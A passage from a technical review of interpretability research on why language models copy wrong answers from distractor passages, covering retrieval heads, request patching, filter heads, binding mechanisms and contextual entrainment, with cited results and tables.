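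Wu and colleagues argue that they did not simply rediscover induction heads. They say that they studied models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, while Olsson and colleagues studied models with less than 1 billion, and that most of their own tasks included no worked examples. Both points concern what the researchers studied rather than how the heads work. The first is also wrong about the earlier study, whose largest model had 13 billion parameters. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) had already applied the random-token test to the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B and found plausible induction heads.

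Neither version of the retrieval-head study gives the number of heads that pass both tests. That number might be hard to interpret anyway, because two lists of top heads can be entirely separate even when the underlying scores are correlated. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) provides an example. It compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. In seven of twelve models, the top 2 per cent of heads on one score included none of the top 2 per cent on the other. Even so, in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

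### One needle in an unrelated haystack

The main criticism of the needle test is that the needle is unlike the text around it. Wu and colleagues chose needles unrelated to the haystack so that only one sentence could answer the question. This makes the results easy to score, but it also lets a head find the needle by topic alone. If no other sentence mentions an institute, a head that can tell Halden from Holm will score no better than one that attends to anything about institutes.

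The wording also helps a head find the needle. In the San Francisco example, the question and the needle share the eight words "the best thing to do in San Francisco". A head that matches wording and a head that matches meaning would both attend to the needle, so the test cannot distinguish them. They would attend to different passages if the gold passage were paraphrased and a distractor passage kept the question's wording.

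Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, also criticise the score itself. Because it credits only exact copies, it can miss heads that find a relevant passage without copying from it word for word. Their alternative measures attention from the question to the gold passage, before the model has produced any of the answer:

query-focused score of head h = 1/|q| · sum over t in q, sum over j in gold of a(t, j)

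Here q is the question, |q| is its number of tokens, and a(t, j) is the head's attention weight from question token t to token j of the gold passage. The prompt puts the passages first so that the question tokens can attend to them. Researchers need to know which passage is gold, but not the answer. Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories, where the irrelevant messages are more natural distractors than the filler text in a needle-in-a-haystack test.

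In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two methods shared only 8 of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64. The researchers call this a substantial divergence. But the model has 1,024 heads, so chance alone would give an overlap of about one head in the top 32 and four in the top 64. The two methods therefore clearly pick out related groups.

Ablating the top 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Ablating the top 32 heads from the original method did far less damage, even though researchers had selected those heads using the needle test. This may be because query-focused heads locate the passage and the copying heads depend on what they find. Zhang and colleagues say they do not fully understand the mechanism.

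Their results also let us check how much the unrelated haystack matters. They used the attention of 16 heads to rank search results on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, and measured how high the relevant passages ranked.

| How the researchers chose the heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original retrieval score, needle test | 43.4 | 27.4 |
| Query-focused score, needle test | 46.8 | 30.9 |
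| Query-focused score, real search questions | 47.5 | 31.9 |

Changing the score produced most of the improvement, while replacing the haystack with real passages added about a point or less. The unrelated haystack seems to be a smaller problem than the critics suggest, at least for ranking.

### Attention to the gold passage and to its rivals

The query-focused score has a more important weakness here, which is that it adds up attention to the gold passage regardless of how the rest is distributed. Suppose one head gives 0.30 of its attention to the gold passage and 0.35 to the distractor passage, while another gives them 0.20 and 0.02. The score ranks the first head higher, even though that head attends more to the distractor.

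Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, put the distractors into the score:

contrastive score = exp(s_gold / T) / [ exp(s_gold / T) + sum over distractors of exp(s_i / T) ]

Here s_gold is the head's attention to the gold passage, s_i is its attention to distractor i, and T is a constant that controls how sharply the score responds to differences in attention. With T at 0.1, the value the researchers used for Llama and Qwen, the first head in the example scores 0.38 and the second 0.86. To choose heads, they gave each model 1,000 real questions, each with one gold passage and 49 passages that a search system had ranked highly for it.

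Averaged over 15 search datasets, the eight best heads by this score beat the eight best query-focused heads by 0.8 to 3.8 points, depending on the model. The gap was much wider on a Quora dataset, where the task is to find duplicates of a question among many near-duplicates. Qwen3-4B scored 61.0 with query-focused heads, 81.2 with contrastive heads and 71.3 with all its heads, so selecting heads by their attention to the gold passage was worse than using all of them. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 74.6 with query-focused heads and 82.3 with contrastive ones, and IBM's Granite model showed almost no gap.

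These results give the account some of the support that the needle test could not. Some heads that attend strongly to relevant passages also attend strongly to similar but irrelevant ones, while other heads in the same model separate the two better. But the researchers ranked passages directly from attention weights and did not have the model answer questions, so the results don't show whether a head that confuses two passages makes the model give the wrong name.

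The contrastive heads were concentrated in the middle layers. Rankings based on these heads barely changed when the researchers removed the last half of the layers from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Rankings based on query-focused heads or the original retrieval heads got worse once the researchers removed more than 30 to 40 per cent of the layers. Much of the information needed to tell similar passages apart is therefore available well before the model produces a token.

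### Whether the heads carry over to other tasks

Zhang and colleagues also object that heads chosen for their copying behaviour generalise poorly across domains. *DySCO* (2026), a method for adjusting attention while a model writes, uses query-focused heads instead for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues cite *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025), but its evidence for their objection is mixed.

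Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three long-context tasks and compared the heads' retrieval scores across tasks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores have the same proportions and 0 when no head scores on both. The similarity between the two question-answering tasks was 0.84 in Llama and 0.87 in Mistral. The similarity between either of these and the third task, in which the model had to cite the documents that support a statement, ranged from 0.44 to 0.74. When the researchers scored heads on the supporting text instead of the document number, similarity to the other scores fell to between 0.07 and 0.28.

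The heads differ between kinds of task, but the two tasks most like answering from retrieved passages share most of their heads. One of these two tasks included distractor paragraphs that a search system had chosen. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each task, so this training may have caused some of the differences.

They also found that using the right heads was not enough. After training on artificial dictionary lookups, Llama shared many retrieval heads with a copy trained on real questions, but its F1 on the task with searched distractors was only 0.48 out of 1. When the researchers patched the activations of 71 shared heads from the better copy into the worse one, F1 rose to 0.73, compared with 0.50 when they patched random heads. The benefit was smaller on many of the other datasets, and on some the patch made the model worse. One explanation they offer is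 that different training changes the information that earlier parts of the network pass to these heads. A retrieval head that works normally could then fail because of what it receives.

### Training models to rely on retrieval heads

If poor retrieval by these heads causes wrong answers, strengthening the heads should reduce the errors. Ma and Okazaki (2026) tried this in *From Interpretability to Performance* with a method called RetMask. They ablated a model's retrieval heads and collected the ablated model's responses to ordinary user requests, then trained the intact model to prefer its own responses to those. After training, the average retrieval score of the 40 heads they had ablated in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose by 0.051, while the other heads' scores barely changed.

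On HELMET, a benchmark of long-context tasks, Llama's average score at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.40 to 48.68. Part of this gain did not depend on retrieval heads, because the same training with randomly chosen non-retrieval heads ablated gave 47.19. The largest relative gains were in writing answers with citations, from 3.09 to 5.25, and in ranking passages, from 13.73 to 18.16.

Answering questions from retrieved passages improved much less, from 58.58 to 59.71. Training the model to prefer its own responses over a smaller model's worked better on this task, reaching 60.83. The results were also weaker in another model, Qwen3-8B, whose overall average rose from 44.73 to 45.62. Ablating random heads instead gave a slightly higher average of 45.86. The researchers attribute Qwen's weaker results to its retrieval ability being spread over more heads, so ablating the top ones does less damage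 and gives a weaker training signal.

The small gain on retrieved passages is only weak evidence for or against the account. Stronger retrieval heads might copy more accurately from the gold passage, but they might also copy more readily from a distractor passage, and an overall score combines the two effects. Ma and Okazaki also chose their heads with the needle test, a limitation they acknowledge, so they may have strengthened heads that find a relevant topic without making the model better at telling two similar passages apart.

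## The selection account: the wrong target is chosen before anything is copied

The retrieval-head account does not explain why the heads attend to the wrong passage. According to the selection account, an earlier step gives them the wrong target, and they then copy "Peter" as they would copy a correct answer.

Selection could fail in two ways. The first is a misread request: the vector at the final "is" should specify the director of the Halden Institute, but it might specify the director of the Holm Institute, or whatever followed an earlier "Institute is". The second is a misaddressed record: the request is right, but the link that should lead from "Halden" to the gold passage leads to the distractor passage. A record is a statement that ties entities together, such as an institute and its director. Different experiments provide evidence about each failure, and most of them examine models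 that are answering correctly.

### Moving a question from one prompt to another

Variengien and Winsor developed a test that separates the request from the answer. They treat each context C as a small table and each request R as a query on it, so R(C) is the right answer. In one of their stories, the city is Valencia, the main character is Christopher and his job is veterinarian. A request for the city returns "Valencia".

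The test needs two prompts. Suppose the first tells a story about Alice in London and asks for the city, while the second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The researchers run both, copy the residual stream at the last position from the first run into the second at one layer, and let the remaining layers finish. Those layers can still attend to every earlier position in the second prompt. If R1 and C1 are the first prompt's request and context, and R2 and C2 are the second's, three answers are informative:

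| Answer after patching | In symbols | What the copied vector contained | Layers in Pythia-2.8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bob" | R2(C2) | Nothing yet that affects the answer | Before 13 |
| "Paris" | R1(C2) | The first prompt's request, but not its answer | 15 and 16 |
| "London" | R1(C1) | The first prompt's answer | After 27 |

The last column gives results for Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 32 layers. When the researchers copied the layer 16 vector from one prompt into another, the model answered the first prompt's question from the second prompt's story, as accurately as it answered questions without patching. They call this request-patching. "Paris" does not appear in the first prompt, so the copied vector cannot have contained it. The vector must have specified what to retrieve, and later layers retrieved it from the second prompt's story.

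The effect appeared abruptly between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model builds the request over several layers at the positions of the question's words, and that attention then moves the result to the last position. A misreading could therefore begin well before the final token.

They repeated the test on 18 open models, from GPT-2 small with 125 million parameters to Llama 2 70b. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70 per cent of the time. In 98 of these, patching at the best layer gave R1(C2) at least 70 per cent of the probability that the unpatched model gave its right answers. On a question-answering task, the effect was strong in layers between about 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network. Patching also worked between prompts with the question before the story and prompts with the question after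 it, so the vector seems to represent the question's meaning rather than its exact wording or position.

The researchers excluded tasks that a model often got wrong, so these results describe how models reach correct answers. Large models also showed little sign of separating request from retrieval in the task that most resembles a matching phrase. The prompt for that task listed pairs of random strings such as "axRPX:ISNak" several times and ended with the first half of one pair. Large models solved it, but request-patching was weak or absent. Variengien and Winsor suggest that the task is so simple that large models prepare and carry out the search in the same layers. If a model processes "Institute is" like the first half of such a pair, there may be no separate request to misread, and the selection account becomes hard to distinguish from the induction account.

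### The heads that fetch the answer

The account also claims that the later heads work normally once they have a target. To check this in Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor patched vectors from prompts that asked for the main character's name into prompts that asked for the season. The model then gave the name an average probability of 0.69 and the season almost none. Heads that had been copying the season stopped, and others began to copy the name. These heads behaved much as they did in ordinary prompts with the same story and question. On average, their attention was 7 per cent lower and their direct effect on the logits 11 per cent lower.

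Redirecting the heads' attention directly worked much less well. The researchers left the request alone and forced every head to distribute its attention over the story as it would if they had asked for the name. The name's average probability was only 0.14, against 0.06 for the season. Feed-forward blocks in the later layers also contributed less to the name than they did after request-patching. Variengien and Winsor speculate that these blocks still had access to the original question and lowered the score of an answer that did not fit it. If that is right, attention to the wrong passage might not be enough to make a model answer "Peter Lang". A wrong request would be more effective because it also changes the input to the feed-forward blocks.

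The heads that retrieve the answer vary from prompt to prompt. One head in layer 22 of Pythia-2.8b attended to the city and raised its logit when the city was Cusco, but contributed little for any other city. A head in layer 20 did the same for Valencia. On average, two prompts shared only 18 per cent of their most influential components, or 23 per cent if both asked for the city. Measurement noise explains little of this variation, since repeated measurements on the same prompt overlapped by 73 per cent or more.

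In the Halden prompt, then, the heads that would copy "Maria" may not be the ones that copy "Peter". Ablating the heads that copy "Peter" could remove the wrong answer without producing the right one. The model might also output "Peter" instead of "Maria" because few heads respond to the name "Maria", in which case correcting the request would not help.

### Misleading a model and repairing it

Variengien and Winsor also made models fail and then tried to repair them, which is closer to the error studied here. They took stories followed by a question about the city and inserted text that named a different city. The two models needed different text. For the small Pythia-410m, the inserted text ended with "the next story is located in a city named" and the wrong city. For Pythia-12b, it was a Russian translation of "The story takes place in a city named" with the wrong city, repeated seven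 times.

For the repair, they used a single clean prompt with a different story and no inserted text. They took the vector at the prompt's last position, from the layer where request-patching works best, and patched it into the runs that contained the misleading text. The city in the clean story was not the right answer to any of the other prompts, so the patch could not help merely by transferring that city.

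| Model | Inserted text | Accuracy without patching | Accuracy with the clean vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | None | 97% | 100% |
| Pythia-410m | English | 0% | 70.5% |
| Pythia-410m | Russian | 84% | 100% |
| Pythia-12b | None | 100% | 98% |
| Pythia-12b | English | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Pythia-12b | Russian | 15.5% | 97.5% |

Each text lowered accuracy mainly in the model the researchers had written it for, and in that model the clean vector restored most of the lost accuracy. The misleading text and the story were both still in the prompt during the repair, so the later layers could find the right city despite the text, as long as they started from a clean vector. In the runs that failed, something had already gone wrong at the last position by the patched layer.

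Variengien guesses that the inserted phrase changes the request from "find the city in the story" to "find what followed these words". The later heads would then correctly carry out the wrong search. The patching does not establish this, because it replaces the whole vector. If an induction head in an early layer had already copied the wrong city into the last position, the patch would remove that copy too, and accuracy would recover in the same way.

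Patching in the opposite direction, from a misled run into the clean one, also leaves open whether the vector contains the wrong request or the wrong city. With the Russian text, this changed Pythia-12b's answer to the clean prompt 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent when the source prompt had no inserted text. The vector from a misled run was thus enough to spoil a clean run, but either kind of content could have had this effect.

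One result doesn't fit either explanation well. In another set of prompts, the inserted text named the right city. The Russian text changed the answer to the clean prompt in only 29 per cent of these cases, not far above the 21 per cent for a harmless control text. If the phrase simply rewrote the request, it should have changed the answer about as often whichever city the text named. Variengien and Winsor leave open whether their method failed here or the model used a different mechanism.

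Neither text contained an exact matching phrase, either. One of the researchers' example prompts ends with "The story takes place in", which the English text does not repeat and the Russian text repeats only in translation. Pythia-12b even answered with the English form of a city name that the text gave in Cyrillic, so any copying must have depended on meaning and not on identical tokens. The researchers also wrote both texts to mislead, and tested only one type of question. The experiment shows that a distractor can corrupt the vector at the last position, but not that ordinary search results do so by sharing the question's wording.

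### Heads whose queries contain the request

Variengien and Winsor patched the whole residual stream, so their results reveal little about which components use the request. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that some attention heads in the open model Llama-70B have queries that contain the request. Their prompts listed several items and then asked for one of a certain kind, such as the fruit. They identified 79 heads, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, that appeared to apply this criterion to the list, and called them filter heads.

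To test these heads, the researchers took the heads' query vectors from a prompt that asked for a fruit, for example, and patched them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. In 86.3 per cent of trials, the model then ranked the fruit in the new list above the other items. The two lists shared no items, so the queries had not simply carried over an answer. The patch still worked in 80 per cent of trials when the first list contained no fruit.

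The researchers tried the same patch on equal numbers of other heads. Patching token induction heads never redirected the choice, and patching concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name, did so in 8 per cent of trials. Choosing an item and copying it therefore seem to depend largely on different heads, as the selection account requires. The filter heads were also necessary. When the researchers stopped them from reading the list, accuracy on prompts the model had answered correctly fell from 100 to 22.5 per cent. Doing the same to 79 random heads left it at 99.6 per cent.

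A model can also select the wrong item when its query is right, because of how it represents the items in their keys. In another experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues patched in the query for a fruit and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 trials.

These criteria were mostly facts the model had learned in training, such as which things are fruits or which people are actors. The model can learn who directs the Halden Institute only from the prompt, so a key at "Maria" or "Peter" would have to reflect a binding it had just formed. The patch was already less reliable for less immediate facts. When the criterion was a person's nationality, it redirected the choice in 50.4 per cent of trials, and in about ten points more when the prompt encouraged the model to recall the relevant facts first.

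The order of the prompt also matters. When the question came before the list, patching the filter heads' queries had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model then judges each item as it reaches it and stores the result in that item's vector as a flag. To test this, they replaced each item's vector with one from a run that asked a different question, choosing the runs so that only one item's vector came from a run in which that item was the right answer. They also patched the final positions with vectors from a run that asked yet another question. As long as they did this at an early or middle layer, the model chose the flagged item, although that item answered neither the question in the prompt nor the patched-in one.

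Retrieval systems can place the question before the passages, after them, or both. If the question comes first, the model could choose the wrong target while processing the distractor passage, and a clean request at the last position might not undo that choice. Request-patching worked across the two orders in Variengien and Winsor's tests, but they replaced the whole residual stream vector, whereas Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced only the queries of selected heads.

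### Three ways to find a record

Each story in the tests by Variengien and Winsor has only one city, so a request for "the city" is enough to find it. The Halden prompt has two directors, and only the binding between person and institute tells them apart. How models follow such bindings is the subject of work by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*. One of their prompts states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. They distinguish three mechanisms that could produce "tea":

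- The positional mechanism uses the record's place in the list. The model works out that Tim is in the fourth record and fetches the drink or food from the fourth record.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question. The model looks for the record that contains "Tim" and fetches what goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. An earlier step has already identified the token "tea", and the last position holds a pointer to that token, which later layers follow to get the word.

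The reflexive mechanism is useful when the answer comes before the word that identifies its record, as "Tim" comes before "tea" when the question is "Who loves tea?" As with "Maria" in the gold passage, the vector at "Tim" holds nothing about the words after it, so a search for tea would not find "Tim". The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and retrieve it when it processes the question.

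All three mechanisms lead to "tea" in the original prompt, so the answer alone cannot show which one the model used. The researchers therefore wrote a second prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They patched the residual stream at the last position from this run into the original one, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism now leads to a different word:

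| Mechanism | What the patched vector specifies | Record it leads to in the original prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second record | Joe loves jam | "jam" |
| Lexical | The record with Ann | Ann loves ale | "ale" |
| Reflexive | The token "pie" | Pete loves pie | "pie" |
| None, if the patch has no effect | | Tim loves tea | "tea" |

"Pie" is also the right answer to the second prompt, so the patch might have copied the answer instead of a pointer to it. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, which the original prompt does not mention. If the vector contained the answer, the model should have output "cod". It did not when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched one layer later. At the earlier layer, the vector held a pointer that pointed to nothing in the original prompt.

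### Position blurs in the middle of a list

The researchers ran these tests on nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, one about which object is in which box and one about which musician played which music on which instrument. Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b did all ten of the study's tasks. The main tests used 20 records per prompt.

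Earlier studies had found strong evidence for the positional mechanism with two or three records. With 20 records, it still determined the answer almost alone when the patched position was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of Gemma-2-2b's answers. Many other answers matched none of the three mechanisms exactly but came from records near the patched position, with fewer coming from records farther away. The vector seems to have encoded the position, but too imprecisely to identify a single record. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with irrelevant sentences to match the length of the 20-record prompts, the results changed only slightly, so the number of records matters more than the length of the text, at least over this range.

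The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are sharper, since each raises the logit of one particular entity. The model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last in its record, and on the reflexive one when the answer comes first.

In the Halden prompt, the model would therefore find "Peter" by the lexical mechanism and "Maria" by the reflexive one. In the box task, Gur-Arieh and colleagues prevented the word in the question that identifies the record from attending to the same word in the list and to the token after it. When the answer came first in the record, this reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. When the answer came last, accuracy was still 90 per cent after they blocked the question word's attention to every entity in the list. To answer "Maria", then, the model may first have to carry a pointer from the gold passage to "Halden Institute" in the final sentence, a step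 it does not need for "Peter". But the records within each of their prompts put the entities in the same order, so the study does not show which mechanism would determine the answer when two passages differ in order.

### A model that combines the mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a formula to predict how a patched model divides its probability among the records. In slightly simplified notation, the score of record i is

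score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the records that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a normal curve centred on p. Its width σ changes with p, so the positional mechanism can be precise at the ends of the list and vague in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w and the width σ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

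The researchers patched Gemma-2-2b 150 times for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r in the music task and averaged the probabilities within each combination. They fitted the formula to 70 per cent of the combinations. On held-out combinations, its predicted distributions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the real ones, where 1 means identical. The study's claim of 95 per cent agreement refers to this similarity, not to the share of individual answers the formula predicts or the share of questions the model answers correctly.

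A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for spreading probability evenly over all the records. The full formula with an exact position in place of the blurred one scored 0.85. When the answer came first in its record, removing the reflexive term lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69, while removing the lexical term lowered it only to 0.94. When the answer came last, removing the lexical term lowered it more, from 0.94 to 0.75. The three mechanisms also affect one another in ways the formula leaves out. For instance, the lexical mechanism has a stronger effect when it leads to a record near the one the positional mechanism favours.

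### Errors on neighbouring records

If the model locates the right record only approximately, it should mistakenly choose neighbouring records more often than distant ones, and make more mistakes in the middle of a long list than at either end. A distractor passage's position would then make it likely to cause errors, whether or not it shares wording with the question.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed this pattern in patched runs, where they had made the mechanisms disagree. In an ordinary prompt, the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms all lead to the same record. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with whichever of the other two was dominant, the model consistently chose that record. A blurred position should therefore do little harm unless the lexical and reflexive mechanisms also fail. The researchers caused this failure by patching in vectors that referred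 to people or things missing from the original prompt. The models then relied on position, and their answers scattered around the patched record.

Long prompts may weaken the other mechanisms even without this patching. To make the task more natural, the researchers put filler sentences between the records, up to 500 tokens at a time. As the filler grew, the lexical mechanism had less effect in Gemma-2-2b and the positional signal became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler in total, position was almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first record. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. Retrieved passages may be harder still, because the filler contained no entities for the model to track, while a passage from a real document may contain a dozen.

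In the main tests, every record in a prompt followed the same template. The researchers repeated the test in two models with 12 phrasings, such as "is stored in", "was left in" and "ended up in" for the boxes, chosen at random for each record. The results were the same, so the pattern does not depend on uniform wording. But they did not test prompts like the Halden one, where a wrong record matches the question's wording and the right one uses different words. The Halden prompt also has only two records, and position is precise in short lists, so a blurred position is unlikely to explain "Peter Lang" there. It could explain a similar error among 20 retrieved passages.

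### Wrong answers in unpatched models

The selection account is about wrong answers that models give without any patching. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, examined such answers in 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words and included 64 random tokens. The model had to give the action paired with one of the nouns. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the right action from the residual stream at the last position, and tested it on prompts not used in training.

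Two of the models made too few mistakes to measure. In the other 14, the probe found the right action in about 32 per cent of the cases the model got wrong, on average. Guessing among the eight actions in the prompt would give 12.5 per cent. The figure ranged from 8 per cent in Pythia-410M to 65 per cent in OPT-1.3B. As a check, the researchers kept the list the same and changed only the noun in the question. The probe's answer tended to change with the noun, so the probe was not just picking up the latest action or any action in the list.

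This counts against the simplest version of the selection account, in which the copying heads receive one wrong target and fetch only the wrong answer. In some of these failures, information about the right answer also reached the last position but did not determine the output. That fits better with several candidates competing, as in the formula of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. But in most failures, the probe did not find the right action. The model may have selected the wrong record in those cases, or it may have encoded the right answer in a way a simple classifier could not detect.

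Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested whether the information could change the answer. They shifted the residual stream at the last position away from the model's answer and towards the probe's whenever the two disagreed. They did this in eight models, with six pairs per prompt and a longer interfering text. Accuracy rose in all eight, by 16.8 percentage points on average. It rose most in Pythia-1.4B, from 32.3 to 75.2 per cent, and only slightly in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, from 24.7 to 28.7 per cent. Shifts of the same size in random directions corrected far fewer errors. The method also made between 3 and 36 per cent of right answers wrong, depending on the model.

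A successful shift shows that the layer can still influence the answer, but not why the model gave the wrong one. Because the shift acts on the answer and not the request, it can't distinguish a misread request from a misaddressed record. Ravulapalli and colleagues do not report whether the wrong actions came from neighbouring pairs, although the 14 models gave between 63 and 178 wrong answers in each test set of 200. Sorting those answers by their distance from the right pair would test the prediction about neighbouring records on errors that patching did not cause.

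## The entrainment account: any word in the context becomes more likely

The induction, retrieval-head and selection accounts all depend on some part of the model singling out the distractor passage. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe an effect that doesn't, which they call contextual entrainment. They found that language models give a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random word unrelated to the question.

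Niu and colleagues distinguish entrainment from the copying done by induction heads because entrainment does not need a match with earlier text and its strength depends partly on what the context means. Induction works much the same way on meaningless sequences as on ordinary text.

### Four kinds of context

The researchers used 15 relations from LRE, a dataset of simple facts such as countries and their capitals. Each prompt consisted of one short context followed by a question that the model could usually answer from its training. For "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the contexts could be:

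- Related, a true fact of the same type about something else: "On the inside, bananas are white."
- Irrelevant, a true fact of a different type: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- Random, a single word drawn from a collection of American English texts: "Promotion".
- Counterfactual, a false statement about something else: "On the inside, bananas are green."

They ran each question with and without the context and compared the logits of the right answer, "orange", and of the distracting word, such as "white" or "Promotion". The models were GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The distracting word's average logit rose in every model with every kind of context. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages without and with the context were:

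| Context | Logit of distracting word | Logit of right answer | Lead of right answer | Probability of distracting word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.94 → 13.02 | 16.72 → 17.47 | 7.78 → 4.45 | 0.005 → 0.03 |
| Irrelevant | 3.05 → 7.96 | 16.68 → 15.45 | 13.63 → 7.49 | 0.00008 → 0.0025 |
| Random word | 3.19 → 7.19 | 16.69 → 15.52 | 13.50 → 8.33 | 0.0003 → 0.0035 |

Niu and colleagues say that the distracting word's probability can rise by a factor of 10 to 100. The average increase for irrelevant and random contexts falls in this range in all five models. With related contexts, where the distracting word is a plausible kind of answer and starts with a higher probability, the average increase is only four- to sevenfold.

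Counterfactual contexts had a larger effect than true ones. When the question was which continent Greece is on, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia". Each continent appears once in its context, so the word's presence alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers conclude that entrainment happens regardless of meaning but that meaning affects its size.

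Related contexts also made the right answer more likely. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of". When a sentence about the primary language of Russia came first, its top answers included "Spanish". A distractor passage can therefore help the model identify the kind of answer needed while also making the wrong answer more likely.

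### Why a hundredfold rise rarely changes the answer

Suppose a distracting word has a probability of 0.00001 and the right answer has 0.38. A hundredfold rise takes the distracting word to 0.001, which still leaves the right answer 380 times as likely. The right answer's logit starts 10.5 above the distracting word's, and the rise reduces that gap by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, to 5.9. A model that always picks the most probable token would give the same answer as before.

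The distracting word wins only if its gain relative to the right answer exceeds the right answer's lead:

(gain of distracting word) − (gain of right answer) > (original lead of right answer)

A logit gain of 4.6 is thus enough for the distracting word to match or overtake the right answer if it starts with at least a hundredth of the right answer's probability. As an invented example, suppose a model gives "Europe" 60 per cent and "Asia" 2 per cent when asked about Greece. If the logit of "Asia" rises by 4.6 and nothing else changes, "Asia" ends up at about 67 per cent and "Europe" at 20. Niu and colleagues report that putting the single word "Asia" before this question can distract Llama-3.1-8B.

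The table shows the same dependence on the starting point. A random word reduced the right answer's lead by 5.2 on average, compared with 3.3 for a word from a related context. But the word from the related context ended up much closer in likelihood to the right answer, because it started closer. Even so, a lead of 4.45 makes the right answer about 86 times as likely as that word. These are averages, and in some prompts the lead will have been much smaller.

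These experiments didn't test contexts that also contain the right answer, as the Halden prompt does. Entrainment could make the model choose "Peter" or "Maria" over a name that appears in neither passage, but it favours "Peter" over "Maria" only if it raises the probability of "Peter" more. The counterfactual contexts suggest that meaning could cause such a difference. Repetition or position in the prompt might too, but Niu and colleagues used one short context at a time and always put it first.

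### Separating presence from shared wording

Related contexts cannot distinguish entrainment from induction because they share the question's sentence form. In "bananas are white", "white" directly follows "are", and the prompt about mangoes ends with "They are", so an induction head could promote "white". Irrelevant contexts share less wording with the question, but a common word such as "is" may still precede both the distracting word and the answer. Only the random word, which has no sentence before it, tests whether appearing in the context is enough to make a word more likely.

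The random word's logit rose by between 1.4 in GPT-2 XL and 4.3 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, so a word can gain logit without a matching phrase. It is less clear how much a matching phrase adds. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rise was almost the same for random and related contexts (4.0 and 4.1), but in Llama-2-7B it was 1.9 for random contexts and 4.1 for related ones. The distracting words also differed between the conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The random word was also among the first tokens of the prompt, which often act as an attention sink, and this may have increased its effect.

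Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *The Intrusion Pathway* by removing the earlier matching cue from controlled prompts while keeping the word that could be copied, its position and the end of the prompt the same. Copying weakened but did not disappear. They call the remaining copying "parroting", and they found that the same heads can also use a matching cue when there is one. A single head may therefore perform both induction and entrainment, which ablation could not separate.

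Larger models respond differently to random words and to sentences that resemble the question. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, repeated the measurements on two older families of open models. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the average rise in the distracting word's logit changed as follows:

| Context | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
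| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 |

Results for the Pythia family changed in the same directions. The counterfactual row can't be compared with Niu and colleagues' results because its false statements were about the subject of the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital. A larger model may have learned enough facts to answer correctly despite them.

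If presence alone produced the rise in every row, the rows should change in the same direction as models grow. The researchers suggest that larger models copy more readily but are also better at filtering out statements that conflict with what they know, and that this filter doesn't apply to a random word because it states nothing. They did not look for the heads or layers responsible. The related row most closely matches a distractor passage like the one about the Holm Institute, and larger models did better on it. The right answer's gain also grew, from 1.35 to 3.34, so at 13 billion parameters the context raised the distracting word's logit by only about half a logit more than the right answer's.

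### Finding entrainment heads

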